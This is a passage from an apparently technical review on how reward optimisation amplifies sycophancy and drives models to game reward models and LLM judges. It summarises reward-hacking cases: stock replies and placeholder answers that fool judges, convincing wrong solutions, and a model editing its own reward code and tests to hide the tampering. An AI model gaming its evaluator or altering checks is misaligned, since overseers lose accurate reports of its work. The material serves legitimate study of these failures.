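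A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. By the theorem, then, agreement increases exactly when the starting model's agreeing replies tend to be those with a high $e^{\beta r}$. Under the exact solution, the average of $g$ is the starting model's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z_x(\beta)$. Subtracting the starting average of $g$ leaves the covariance, which proves the theorem.

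If each reply either agrees or corrects, the formula simplifies to Corollary 2:

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p_1 p_0}{Z_x(\beta)}\,\big(m^1_\beta - m^0_\beta\big)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the starting shares of agreeing and correcting replies, and $m^1_\beta$ and $m^0_\beta$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over each kind of reply. In the worked example at $\beta = 2$, $p_1p_0$ is 0.21, $m^1_\beta - m^0_\beta$ is 6.39 and $Z_x$ is 2.92. The change is 0.46, which takes agreement from 30% to 76%, as before.

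The product $p_1 p_0$ is the factor $p(1-p)$ from the gradient. Shapira and colleagues infer that a starting model confident in its own knowledge, which almost never agrees with a false belief, is effectively safe from amplification. That holds only if the pressure stays moderate or the gap is zero or negative. With a one-point gap, a generator that initially agrees 1% of the time will agree 7% of the time at $\beta = 2$, but 60% at $\beta = 5$.

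Theorem 2 concerns weak pressure. When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in agreement on one prompt is approximately

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(A, r) = \beta\,p_1 p_0\,\Delta^{\text{mean}}(x)$$

The direction then depends on the ordinary reward gap. By the theorem, average agreement over many prompts rises if the average covariance is positive and $\beta$ is small enough.

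That average gives the most weight to prompts where the generator is undecided, so agreement can rise overall even though correction scores higher on most prompts. Suppose 35% of prompts have a gap of +1 and the generator agrees on them half the time, while the other 65% have a gap of −1 and it agrees on them 5% of the time. Average agreement starts at 21% and rises under weak pressure. Under very strong pressure it approaches 35%, as the generator comes to agree on nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second.

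### Why strong pressure can reverse the direction

The ordinary gap can mislead when the pressure is strong. Exponentials grow so fast that a few very high scores can dominate $m^1_\beta$ or $m^0_\beta$. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example in which all agreeing replies score 1 and nearly all corrections score 0, but a few corrections score much higher. The table below gives agreement rates for that example with specific numbers, alongside the simple case and the mirror image. The generator starts at 30% agreement in each column.

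| $\beta$ | Agreeing replies score 1, corrections 0 | The same, but 1 correction in 100 scores 3 | Corrections score 1, agreeing replies 0, but 1 agreeing reply in 100 scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 49% | 16% |
| 2 | 76% | 39% | 23% |
| 3 | 90% | 9% | 64% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.2% | 99% |

In the middle column the average gap is +0.97, and agreement rises at first. Above a $\beta$ of about 2.2, the rare, excellent corrections gain enough probability to push agreement below its starting level. The last column is more worrying for developers. The average gap is −0.97, so developers who audited average scores would find that the reward model favours correction, and a lightly trained model would agree less. Stronger training would then shift the model towards the one agreeing reply in a hundred that the reward model overrates.

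Theorem 3 gives the matching result for best-of-N selection:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\,U_x^{N-1}\big)$$

Selecting the highest-scoring of $N$ samples multiplies the probability of a reply $y$ by $N\,U_x(y)^{N-1}$, where $U_x(y)$ is the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher than $y$. The exponent is $N-1$ because the other $N-1$ samples must all score lower. With 16 samples, a reply at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while one at the median becomes about 1/2,000 as likely. Unlike the KL solution, this formula describes the procedure exactly, provided no two replies tie for the top score.

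Rare high scores can reverse the direction here too. With the scores in the middle column, the winner agrees 89% of the time when there are 16 samples, 64% when there are 64, and 17% when there are 256. A result measured at one level of pressure may therefore be wrong for another.

### How group normalisation hides the size of the gap

In the KL solution, a small gap has a small effect. At $\beta = 2$, a gap of 0.01 raises agreement only from 30% to 30.4%. One widely used training algorithm greatly weakens this limit on the effect of small gaps.

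The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to train models with their grading rubrics. For each prompt the generator writes a group of $G$ replies, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, the number that determines how strongly to reinforce that reply:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

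Suppose a group has three agreeing replies and five corrections, and each agreeing reply scores 0.1 higher than each correction. The mean is 0.0375 above the corrections' score, and the standard deviation is 0.0484. Each agreeing reply gets an advantage of $0.0625/0.0484 = +1.29$, and each correction gets $-0.0375/0.0484 = -0.77$. If the gap is 0.01 instead, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation all shrink tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the constant matters only when the gap is far smaller. Some also use the sample standard deviation, which gives +1.21 and −0.72.

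After normalisation, the two kinds of reply differ by about 2.07, so a gap of a hundredth of a point affects the update as much as a gap of two points would without normalisation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a more extreme case. If one reply in a group of eight scores slightly higher than the other seven, it gets an advantage of +2.47 and the others get −0.35, as if it were the only correct answer.

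Normalisation also changes how the push depends on the generator's starting behaviour. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that, for large groups, GRPO follows the ordinary gradient divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two kinds of reply that standard deviation is $|\Delta|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so for a positive gap the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\Delta\,p(1-p)}{\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

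Only the sign of the gap now matters, not its size. At 1% agreement, the new factor is 0.1 instead of 0.01, so a generator that rarely agrees is also less protected.

This complete loss of scale occurs only when agreement alone affects the scores. Real replies also differ in length, detail and polish. If those differences give the scores a standard deviation of one point, a gap of 0.1 stays at about 0.1 after normalisation. The danger is greatest on prompts where the evaluator scores the replies nearly equally, though much of the remaining difference there may be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small standard deviation makes updates on such prompts disproportionately noisy. Random errors partly cancel because they favour agreement on some prompts and count against it on others, but a slight preference for agreement on every prompt does not.

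Developers can leave out the division by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, only subtracts the group mean. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this change improved the quality and variety of replies when the scores came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. Although the experiment did not measure sycophancy, keeping the true scale of the scores should also keep a small preference for agreement small.

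### Testing the prediction

To measure how often the gap is positive, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote the 64 agreeing replies when instructed to support the user's position and the 64 corrections when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 replies.

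The gap was positive for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correction therefore had a higher average reward than agreement on most prompts.

The measurement has some weaknesses. The instructions for agreeing replies also told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, so the reward models may have been responding to confidence or warmth as well as agreement. Some prompts also don't clearly contain a false belief. One of the paper's examples asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, and one listed template has the user suggest the correct answer. Agreeing with a correct answer deserves a high score, so any prompts from that template in the count would inflate the share of harmful gaps.

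The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to ordinary replies from a different model. As N grew, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. Some match was likely because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the replies. It was not guaranteed, though, because the gap was measured on replies that another model had been instructed to write, and best-of-N depends more on the highest scores than on the average.

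The evidence about training itself is weaker. A public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than the version it started from. Shapira and colleagues did not train that model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gaps they measured.

The rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues fills part of this gap by tracking agreement through training against judges with fixed instructions. The difference in inappropriate agreement between models trained on opposite rubrics widened steadily, from 1.1 percentage points at step 250 to 1.7 at step 500, before reaching 3.0. At step 10, the difference in the average agreeability of replies was in the expected direction for only 14 of the 20 pairs, but by step 250 it was for all 20. A slight, steady preference in the judge had a growing effect on the model, as the gradient formula implies.

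### Sycophancy before preference training

Amplification may explain little of the sycophancy users see if models are already sycophantic when this training starts. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make that case in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. They compared the models before and after preference training. The earlier checkpoint had finished supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a similar method, which trains the generator on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the percentage of replies counted as sycophantic before and after the preference stage.

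| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates or defers to the user in social situations | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every comparison, the SFT checkpoint's score was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's score on opinions, came during a final stage of reinforcement learning that used tasks with checkable answers rather than preferences.

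These results are strong evidence against the idea that most sycophancy comes from preference training, but weaker evidence about amplification. In the formulas, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model at the start of preference training, here the SFT checkpoint, so its existing sycophancy is the starting value $p$. The formulas imply that sycophancy rises only where the reward gap is positive and falls where it is negative, and Shapira and colleagues found negative gaps on most prompts. Yang and colleagues did not measure reward gaps, so their nine comparisons cannot show whether each model moved in the direction its gap would predict.

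Percentages also understate changes near the top of the scale. Tülu 3's move from 84.8% to 92.0% on opinions doubles the odds of agreement, from 5.6 to 11.5. A model with no leaning would score 50% on that test, so the SFT checkpoint already had 83% of the final model's excess over 50%. Dividing the raw scores would give 92%.

A different test of OLMo 3 showed a much larger effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, followed by one of 11 short challenges such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues had used four increasingly forceful rebuttals in a row. The SFT checkpoint already gave in to these in most cases, so its sycophancy had less room to increase.

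Much of OLMo 3's preference data pairs a preferred reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with a rejected reply from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. Training on those pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate from 12% to 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels and kept the same replies, training instead lowered the rate from 12% to 0.6%.

The same data make the gap hard to explain, because the preferred replies were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time, which would suggest that training should reduce sycophancy. The gap probably comes from the two models that wrote the replies, since Qwen3-32B gave way to pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO in effect rewards any reply that the model that wrote the preferred replies is more likely to produce than the model that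 wrote the rejected ones, including replies to challenges that hardly appear in the data. Across 15 models trained on different pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

Theorem 1 fits this result because it applies to whatever reward the training implicitly maximises. The account is weaker at the step from labels to reward. Theorem 4 derives the gap from raters' choices between agreeing and correcting replies, and it assumes that the data contain such choices for the prompts in question. Here the data contained almost none, and the model generalised from other differences between the replies.

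The dispute also comes partly from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every pretrained model already shifted towards that answer, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger with a record of being wrong. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which this shift appeared within the first few billion tokens of OLMo 2's pretraining.

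In the other test, the user objected after the model had answered. When the objection gave no reason and no alternative, the three pretrained models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every later checkpoint abandoned its answer more often than the pretrained model it came from, even on questions where both had been equally certain. This behaviour was already present after SFT. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

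Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. They measure a claim's influence as a change in log-odds, the same unit as $\beta\Delta$, and a model changes its answer only if that influence exceeds the correct answer's initial lead. Later training stages multiplied that lead by roughly two to twenty. A trained model can therefore change its answer less often than the pretrained model it came from while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

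Checkpoints show when a model became sycophantic, but the optimisation that amplified the behaviour may have taken place in an earlier model. Much of the SFT data for the three models that Yang and colleagues studied came from more advanced models that had already been through preference training. A new model that imitates their answers can pick up their sycophancy before any evaluator has scored it. Pretraining text collected since chat assistants became common may also contain sycophantic answers.

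## How training settles on a reply that is always accepted

A sycophantic generator still responds to the prompt, since its reply depends on what the user believes. But some training runs end with a generator whose replies hardly depend on the prompt. It repeats the same phrase, subject or empty form for every user, because the evaluator accepts that reply whatever the question is.

### Why the prompt stops mattering

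The generator uses one set of parameters for all prompts, and each update follows the average gradient over a batch of them. A change that raises the reward on every prompt counts in full, while changes that help with different prompts pull in different directions and partly cancel. To see how much this matters, split the gradient from prompt $i$ into a part $u$ that all prompts share and a part $v_i$ of its own. For a batch of $M$ prompts, the update follows

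$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i = u + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} v_i$$

If the $v_i$ have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, their average is shorter than each of them by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$. In a batch of 100 prompts, each $v_i$ must therefore be ten times as long as the shared part $u$ to match it in the update. A phrase that wins approval after any question contributes to $u$, whereas the fact that muscle does not turn into fat contributes to the $v_i$ of one prompt and perhaps a few like it.

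This sketch overstates the handicap, because many prompts also draw on the same real skills. Better arithmetic raises the reward on thousands of word problems, and in one experiment described below, a generator tripled its accuracy before settling on a stock reply.

Stock replies also start out rare, and under the gradient formula $\Delta\,p(1-p)$ a rare reply spreads slowly. If a stock reply always earns a reward of 1 and every other reply earns 0, 88% of the updates needed to raise it from 0.1% to 90% of replies happen before it reaches 1%, and fewer than 3% happen between 10% and 90%. The average reward therefore stays flat for most of the run and then jumps.

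As with agreement, a KL penalty keeps a stock reply from becoming the usual one only under moderate pressure. If the stock reply scores one point higher than the alternatives and starts at 0.1% of replies, it ends at 13% when $\beta = 5$ and at 96% when $\beta = 10$.

### Why training does not move on

Once the generator gives the stock reply almost every time, training has little signal left to change it. GRPO compares each reply's score with its group's average, so a group in which all replies score the same provides no signal. If the generator gives the stock reply 99% of the time, about 94% of groups of six will contain only that reply.

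When the generator produces a different reply, that reply must score higher than the stock reply to become more common. If the evaluator already gives the stock reply the maximum score, even a correct and careful answer can only match it. An honest answer that the evaluator rejects becomes rarer still. Only the KL penalty, if the run has one, pulls the generator back towards the variety of replies it gave earlier.

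Variety can disappear in two ways, which a standard identity from information theory separates:

$$H(Y) = H(Y\mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the total variety of the generator's replies. $H(Y\mid X)$ measures the average variety among replies to a single prompt, and the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the reply depends on the prompt. If the generator gives every prompt the same stock reply in many different wordings, $H(Y\mid X)$ stays high while $I(X;Y)$ falls to nearly zero. Developers who check only whether repeated samples differ can therefore miss the stock reply.

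*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a related collapse that started with the training data. Its developers had split each recorded interaction into several training examples that shared a long opening, and training on them quickly collapsed. They link this to a known failure in which the differences between rewards vanish and the generator degenerates. Using only one example from each recording solved the problem.

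### Weddings

In an early case, Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that predicted positive sentiment. The model then steered every story towards a wedding party, however the story began. The transition usually made sense, though at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The prompts came from a fiction dataset, so the case does not show how the model responded to other requests. A blog post described the case in 2022, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning.

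Dharna and colleagues suggest that human labellers consistently rated wedding stories as very positive. Christiano's own explanation is that a weak predictor of sentiment is probably more confident that a wedding is a happy event than that a reunion or a promotion is, so the wedding gets the highest predicted score even if readers would enjoy the other endings just as much. If so, more labels showing that people like happy endings of every kind might have helped. The retelling does not mention a fix.

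### Openings without an answer

Later cases involve LLM judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run on reasoning questions in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question, a reference answer and the generator's reply, and only had to decide whether the reply matched the reference. The generator's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model surged. It had come to produce short phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them.

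The researchers then gave ten empty replies, including some single punctuation marks, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table gives the percentage each judge accepted, first on average and then for the most successful combination of reply and question set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
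| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge on 160,000 examples | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Newer judges may do better than these, but for training, a judge's highest false-positive rate on any single reply matters more than its average. The average describes replies that someone chose in advance, whereas training favours whichever reply the judge accepts most often. A judge that rejects nearly every bad answer can still reward a generator that has collapsed to one bad answer the judge reliably accepts.

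The last two rows show the repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing judge-training dataset, had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. These sentences typically describe what the solution will do without doing it, so the researchers labelled them all as wrong. Ordinary training as a judge had already cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the truncated answers to the training data removed most of the rest. The repaired judge agreed with human graders about as well as before.

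None of the ten test replies appeared among the truncated answers, so the judge had learned more than a list of banned phrases. But the test used a fixed set of replies, and a generator in training can come across new ones. When the researchers searched for text similar to the known phrases, they found others that fooled GPT-4o.

Two simpler remedies gave mixed results. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Hiding the question cut the larger model's rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. A judge also often needs to see such general questions to assess the answers.

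### Placeholders

A judge that sees the question may start to answer it, and one training run came to depend on this. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose ideas in response to research questions. The judge compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question and awarded 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The average reward stayed near zero until about epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), rose sharply, and settled near 1 by epoch 11. It rose because the generator had begun to write a placeholder in place of an idea, not because the ideas had improved. The judge had the abstract in its context, so it filled in the missing idea and awarded the point for a match.

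The reward curve has the shape the gradient formula predicts for a rare reply that is always accepted. Honest ideas earned almost no reward, so the placeholder had little competition. Salimi and colleagues found the problem by reading rewarded samples and fixed it by changing the judge.

The researchers tried more than fifty ways of prompting the judge and settled on a panel of three copies of one model, in which two debate whether the idea matches and the third decides. Seven experts labelled 177 ideas from several training runs, and the researchers used these to compare judges. When a single judge accepted an idea, it was wrong 15% of the time, while the panel made no such errors. But the panel accepted only 30% of the good ideas, compared with 49% for the single judge.

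The panel's perfect record rests on few cases. Its accuracy and its acceptance rate for good ideas imply that it accepted about 17 of the 177 ideas, and 17 correct acceptances are compatible with a true error rate as high as 16%. Better evidence for the panel is that a model trained against it produced real ideas, which experts rated above those of competing systems. But a stricter judge gives a larger advantage to any stock reply it accepts, because it accepts fewer honest ideas.

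### Stock features in otherwise useful replies

A generator can also keep doing its task while adding a feature that always pays. The self-praise in *Qwen-AgentWorld* consisted of statements that an operation had succeeded, and the model also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. The developers made three changes:

- Programs checked some of the predictions for correctness, and the reward combined the judge's scores with these checks in a ratio of nine to one.
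- The judge's instructions required an exact match for any content that the real environment fully determines, so praise there earned nothing.
- A parser passed only the predicted output to the judge, without the generator's reasoning.

The developers used all three together and do not give separate results for each.

Hiding the generator's comments from the judge also helped in a case that Dharna and colleagues recount. A system called ACES wrote programming puzzles, and a second model labelled each puzzle with the skills it required. The generator began to add comments that described simple code as requiring advanced skills, and the labeller copied those claims. The researchers solved this by showing the labeller only the code.

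The reward formula can determine which stock feature emerges. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a reward model that checks each step. When the share of correct steps counted towards the reward, the model split simple operations into many tiny steps. When the formula instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put the whole solution into one step.

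In a third, more severe failure, the generator appended unrelated problems that it had already solved, and the reward model graded those instead. Training reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this exploit with format rules that allowed one final answer and nothing after it. No format rule would have prevented another of their runs from collapsing onto identical wrong answers, because that run rewarded agreement with the majority of the generator's own solutions.

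### Training on the answer to "Is the answer correct?"

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, follow one setup through improvement, collapse and repair. They wanted to train a model on mathematics without an answer key. For each solution $y$ to a problem $x$, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward:

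$$r(x,y) = \log P_{\text{eval}}(\text{Yes}\mid x,y)$$

The reward was zero if the evaluator was certain that the solution was right, and fell without limit as the probability of "Yes" approached zero. The generator was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and the problems came from GSM8K. In the main run, the generator also acted as the evaluator.

Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a run that used the true answers. As training continued, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The generator had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Its reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the problem. It repeated the final answer many times, or declared that the answer was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the evaluator's mistakes to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "Yes" that survey researchers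 also find in people.

The collapse did not depend on the generator judging itself. Accuracy also peaked and then declined against two frozen evaluators, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3. In another run, the researchers averaged the generator's own rewards with those of three frozen models from different developers. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed because the generator found formulas that most of the evaluators accepted.

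Stopping early avoids the collapse, but developers need some known answers to tell when accuracy has peaked. The researchers put known answers to better use by showing them to the evaluator before asking the question. When they did this on 10% of prompts, accuracy remained stable throughout the long run, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

The paper's explanation is that a few verifiable examples anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. Another possible explanation is that the parameters are shared across prompts. Only the evaluator's prompt contained the correct answer, so the generator could not behave well only on the problems with an answer key. The same parameters produce the reward-raising stock phrase on every prompt, so penalizing it on a few prompts lowers its probability on all of them.

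The logarithm probably matters as well. Suppose an honest, correct solution gets a "Yes" with probability 90%, while a wrong one with the stock phrase gets 99%. The phrase gains 0.095 points on an ordinary prompt. If the evaluator is given the true answer, it might give the wrong solution a "Yes" with probability 0.1%, which loses about 6.9 points. If the evaluator has the true answer on 10% of prompts, the average loss is eight times the average gain. At 1%, the average loss is about three quarters of the gain, which would slow the drift without quite stopping it.

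If the reward were the probability itself, a rejection could lower it by at most one point, and showing the evaluator known answers on 1% of prompts would offset only about a ninth of the gain. The finding that 1% nearly suffices may therefore depend on the form of reward used. It also comes from one small model and problems with whole-number answers. Many questions people ask a chat assistant have no such answer to show the evaluator.

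Another of their experiments is closer to sycophancy. During training, the generator saw the true answer next to each question, so agreeing with it was always right. At test time the researchers supplied a random answer, and the generator tended to justify it. This happened even when the training reward was an exact check against the true answer. The researchers then had the evaluator judge whether the solution led logically from the problem to its answer, even if that answer was incorrect. After training with this evaluator, the generator solved over 80% of problems despite the random answers.

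### A habit or a model of the evaluator

None of these collapses requires the generator to represent its evaluator. A phrase that happens to score well becomes more common, just as agreement does. The wedding parties and the short openings could have arisen this way. But a generator might also learn something more general, such as what the evaluator checks and what it overlooks. The difference would matter when developers repair the evaluator. A habit that no longer scores well should fade, but knowledge of the evaluator could help the generator find another weakness.

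Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for this kind of generalisation in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks that it could game, first by agreeing with users' political views and later by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward.

The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about one in 700), and in seven of those it also changed the tests in a way that hid the edit. A model not trained on the earlier tasks never tampered in 100,000 attempts, so some effect of that training carried over. Retraining the model to behave well on the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Because the earlier tasks also rewarded tampering with a checklist, the result does not show that sycophancy alone leads to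 reward tampering.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) measured what a generator learns before it visibly exploits its evaluator. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, using a test program with three known weaknesses to assign reward and a complete set of tests to measure real success. Because the evaluator was a program, the findings apply to people and LLM judges only by analogy. During training, the share of solutions that passed the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%.

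At each stage the researchers showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and what weakness would explain that. Two other models graded the answers. The model's scores passed a set threshold at step 27 for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting acceptance, and step 103 for explaining the weakness. The model did not begin exploiting the tests frequently until step 164.

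The scores also predicted how often the model would later exploit the tests. Some versions of the model exploited the tests less than 5% of the time but scored highly on all three questions. Twenty training steps later, their rate was 37%. Versions that already exploited the tests 15 to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

Beigi and colleagues then changed the reward partway through training. When they fixed two of the three weaknesses, the model shifted to exploiting the third, and its answers about that weakness improved 12 to 17 steps before its behaviour changed. When they switched to the complete tests, exploitation fell from 40% of solutions to 3%, but the scores on the three questions hardly changed. After they restored the flawed tests, exploitation became frequent again within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

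The model's quick return to exploiting the tests is weaker evidence than it looks that it has a model of the evaluator. With the group-normalised gradient, a generator that starts by exploiting the tests 0.1% of the time needs about seven times as many updates to reach 25% as one that starts from 3%, so a leftover habit could explain most of the difference in speed. The model's unchanged answers are better evidence because they show that it could still identify the weakness after it had almost stopped using it. A developer who saw only its behaviour under the complete tests would have concluded that the problem was gone.

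The researchers also tested whether this knowledge contributes to the exploitation. They found directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to high scores on the three questions, and removed them. Exploitation fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. The model also produced fewer solutions that passed the flawed tests while solving part of the real problem, and more ordinary failures. The directions therefore seem to support fitting the evaluator in general, including through solutions that partly solve the real problem, so removing them does not reduce exploitation alone.

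## When the evaluator cannot tell a convincing error from a correct answer

Training can favour replies that address the question and show their working but still get it wrong. These are harder to spot than a stock reply, which is obvious once somebody reads the output. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a training run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The generator correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter LLM judge, which saw the problem and the solution but no answer key, scored the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

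### The gap between acceptance and accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measures the problem as the judge's pass rate minus the generator's true accuracy. Let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (its true-positive rate) and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts (its false-positive rate). The judge then accepts

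$$\text{pass rate} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

of all answers, and subtracting $a$ gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t)$$

The gap grows when wrong answers pass and shrinks when correct answers fail. Since $f$ is at most 1 and the second term is never negative, the gap cannot exceed $1-a$, the share of answers the generator gets wrong.

One of Zhou's models began with an accuracy of 20.9%. Its judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, so the pass rate was 71.6%, already 51 points above accuracy. At that accuracy, the gap could not exceed 79 points with any judge, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. How close training brings the gap to this ceiling is more informative than the ceiling itself.

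It isn't obvious that training should widen the gap. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO with a judge that makes errors at fixed rates. They show that the direction of learning depends only on the sign of $t - f$. If the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers die out, and the judge's errors only slow this. Zhou's judge started with $t - f$ at 0.31, so by this analysis accuracy should have risen.

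The weak point is the assumption of fixed rates, and Rad and colleagues note that these rates may drift during training. Suppose 20% of a generator's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 96% of those. Another 40% are convincing errors, of which it accepts 99%, and the last 40% are clumsy errors, of which it accepts 31%. Overall, it accepts 65% of wrong answers. If the developer repeatedly discards the rejected answers and trains the generator to reproduce the remaining mix, accuracy rises from 20% to 31% over three rounds as the clumsy errors disappear. By then nearly all the remaining errors are convincing, so the judge accepts 97% of wrong answers and $t - f$ has fallen to −0.01. Accuracy then declines towards zero.

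A judge's average error rates are therefore a poor guide to where training will end. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from experiments on a simple task with hand-specified error patterns. Some patterns delayed learning, some stopped it early and some made it collapse, and neither the overall error rate nor $t - f$ predicted which would happen.

### More convincing, with the same accuracy

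Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on GSM8K. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without an answer key. DPO then trained it to prefer an answer it had accepted to one it had rejected. Zhou kept accuracy low by switching off the model's reasoning mode and asking only for a final answer with a trace of the working. Zhou also checked the answers against the true ones, but kept the results out of both judging and training.

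On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Five rounds of training produced a similar result on a smaller set of questions, with a pass rate near 90% and no clear change in accuracy.

Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made the judge more lenient rather than the answers more convincing. Zhou ruled this out by having the original, untrained judge score wrong answers from before and after training. On 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%, going from the lowest among the judges to the highest. After training, the wrong answers that passed were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic. They were shorter than those that passed before training, so padding does not explain why they passed.

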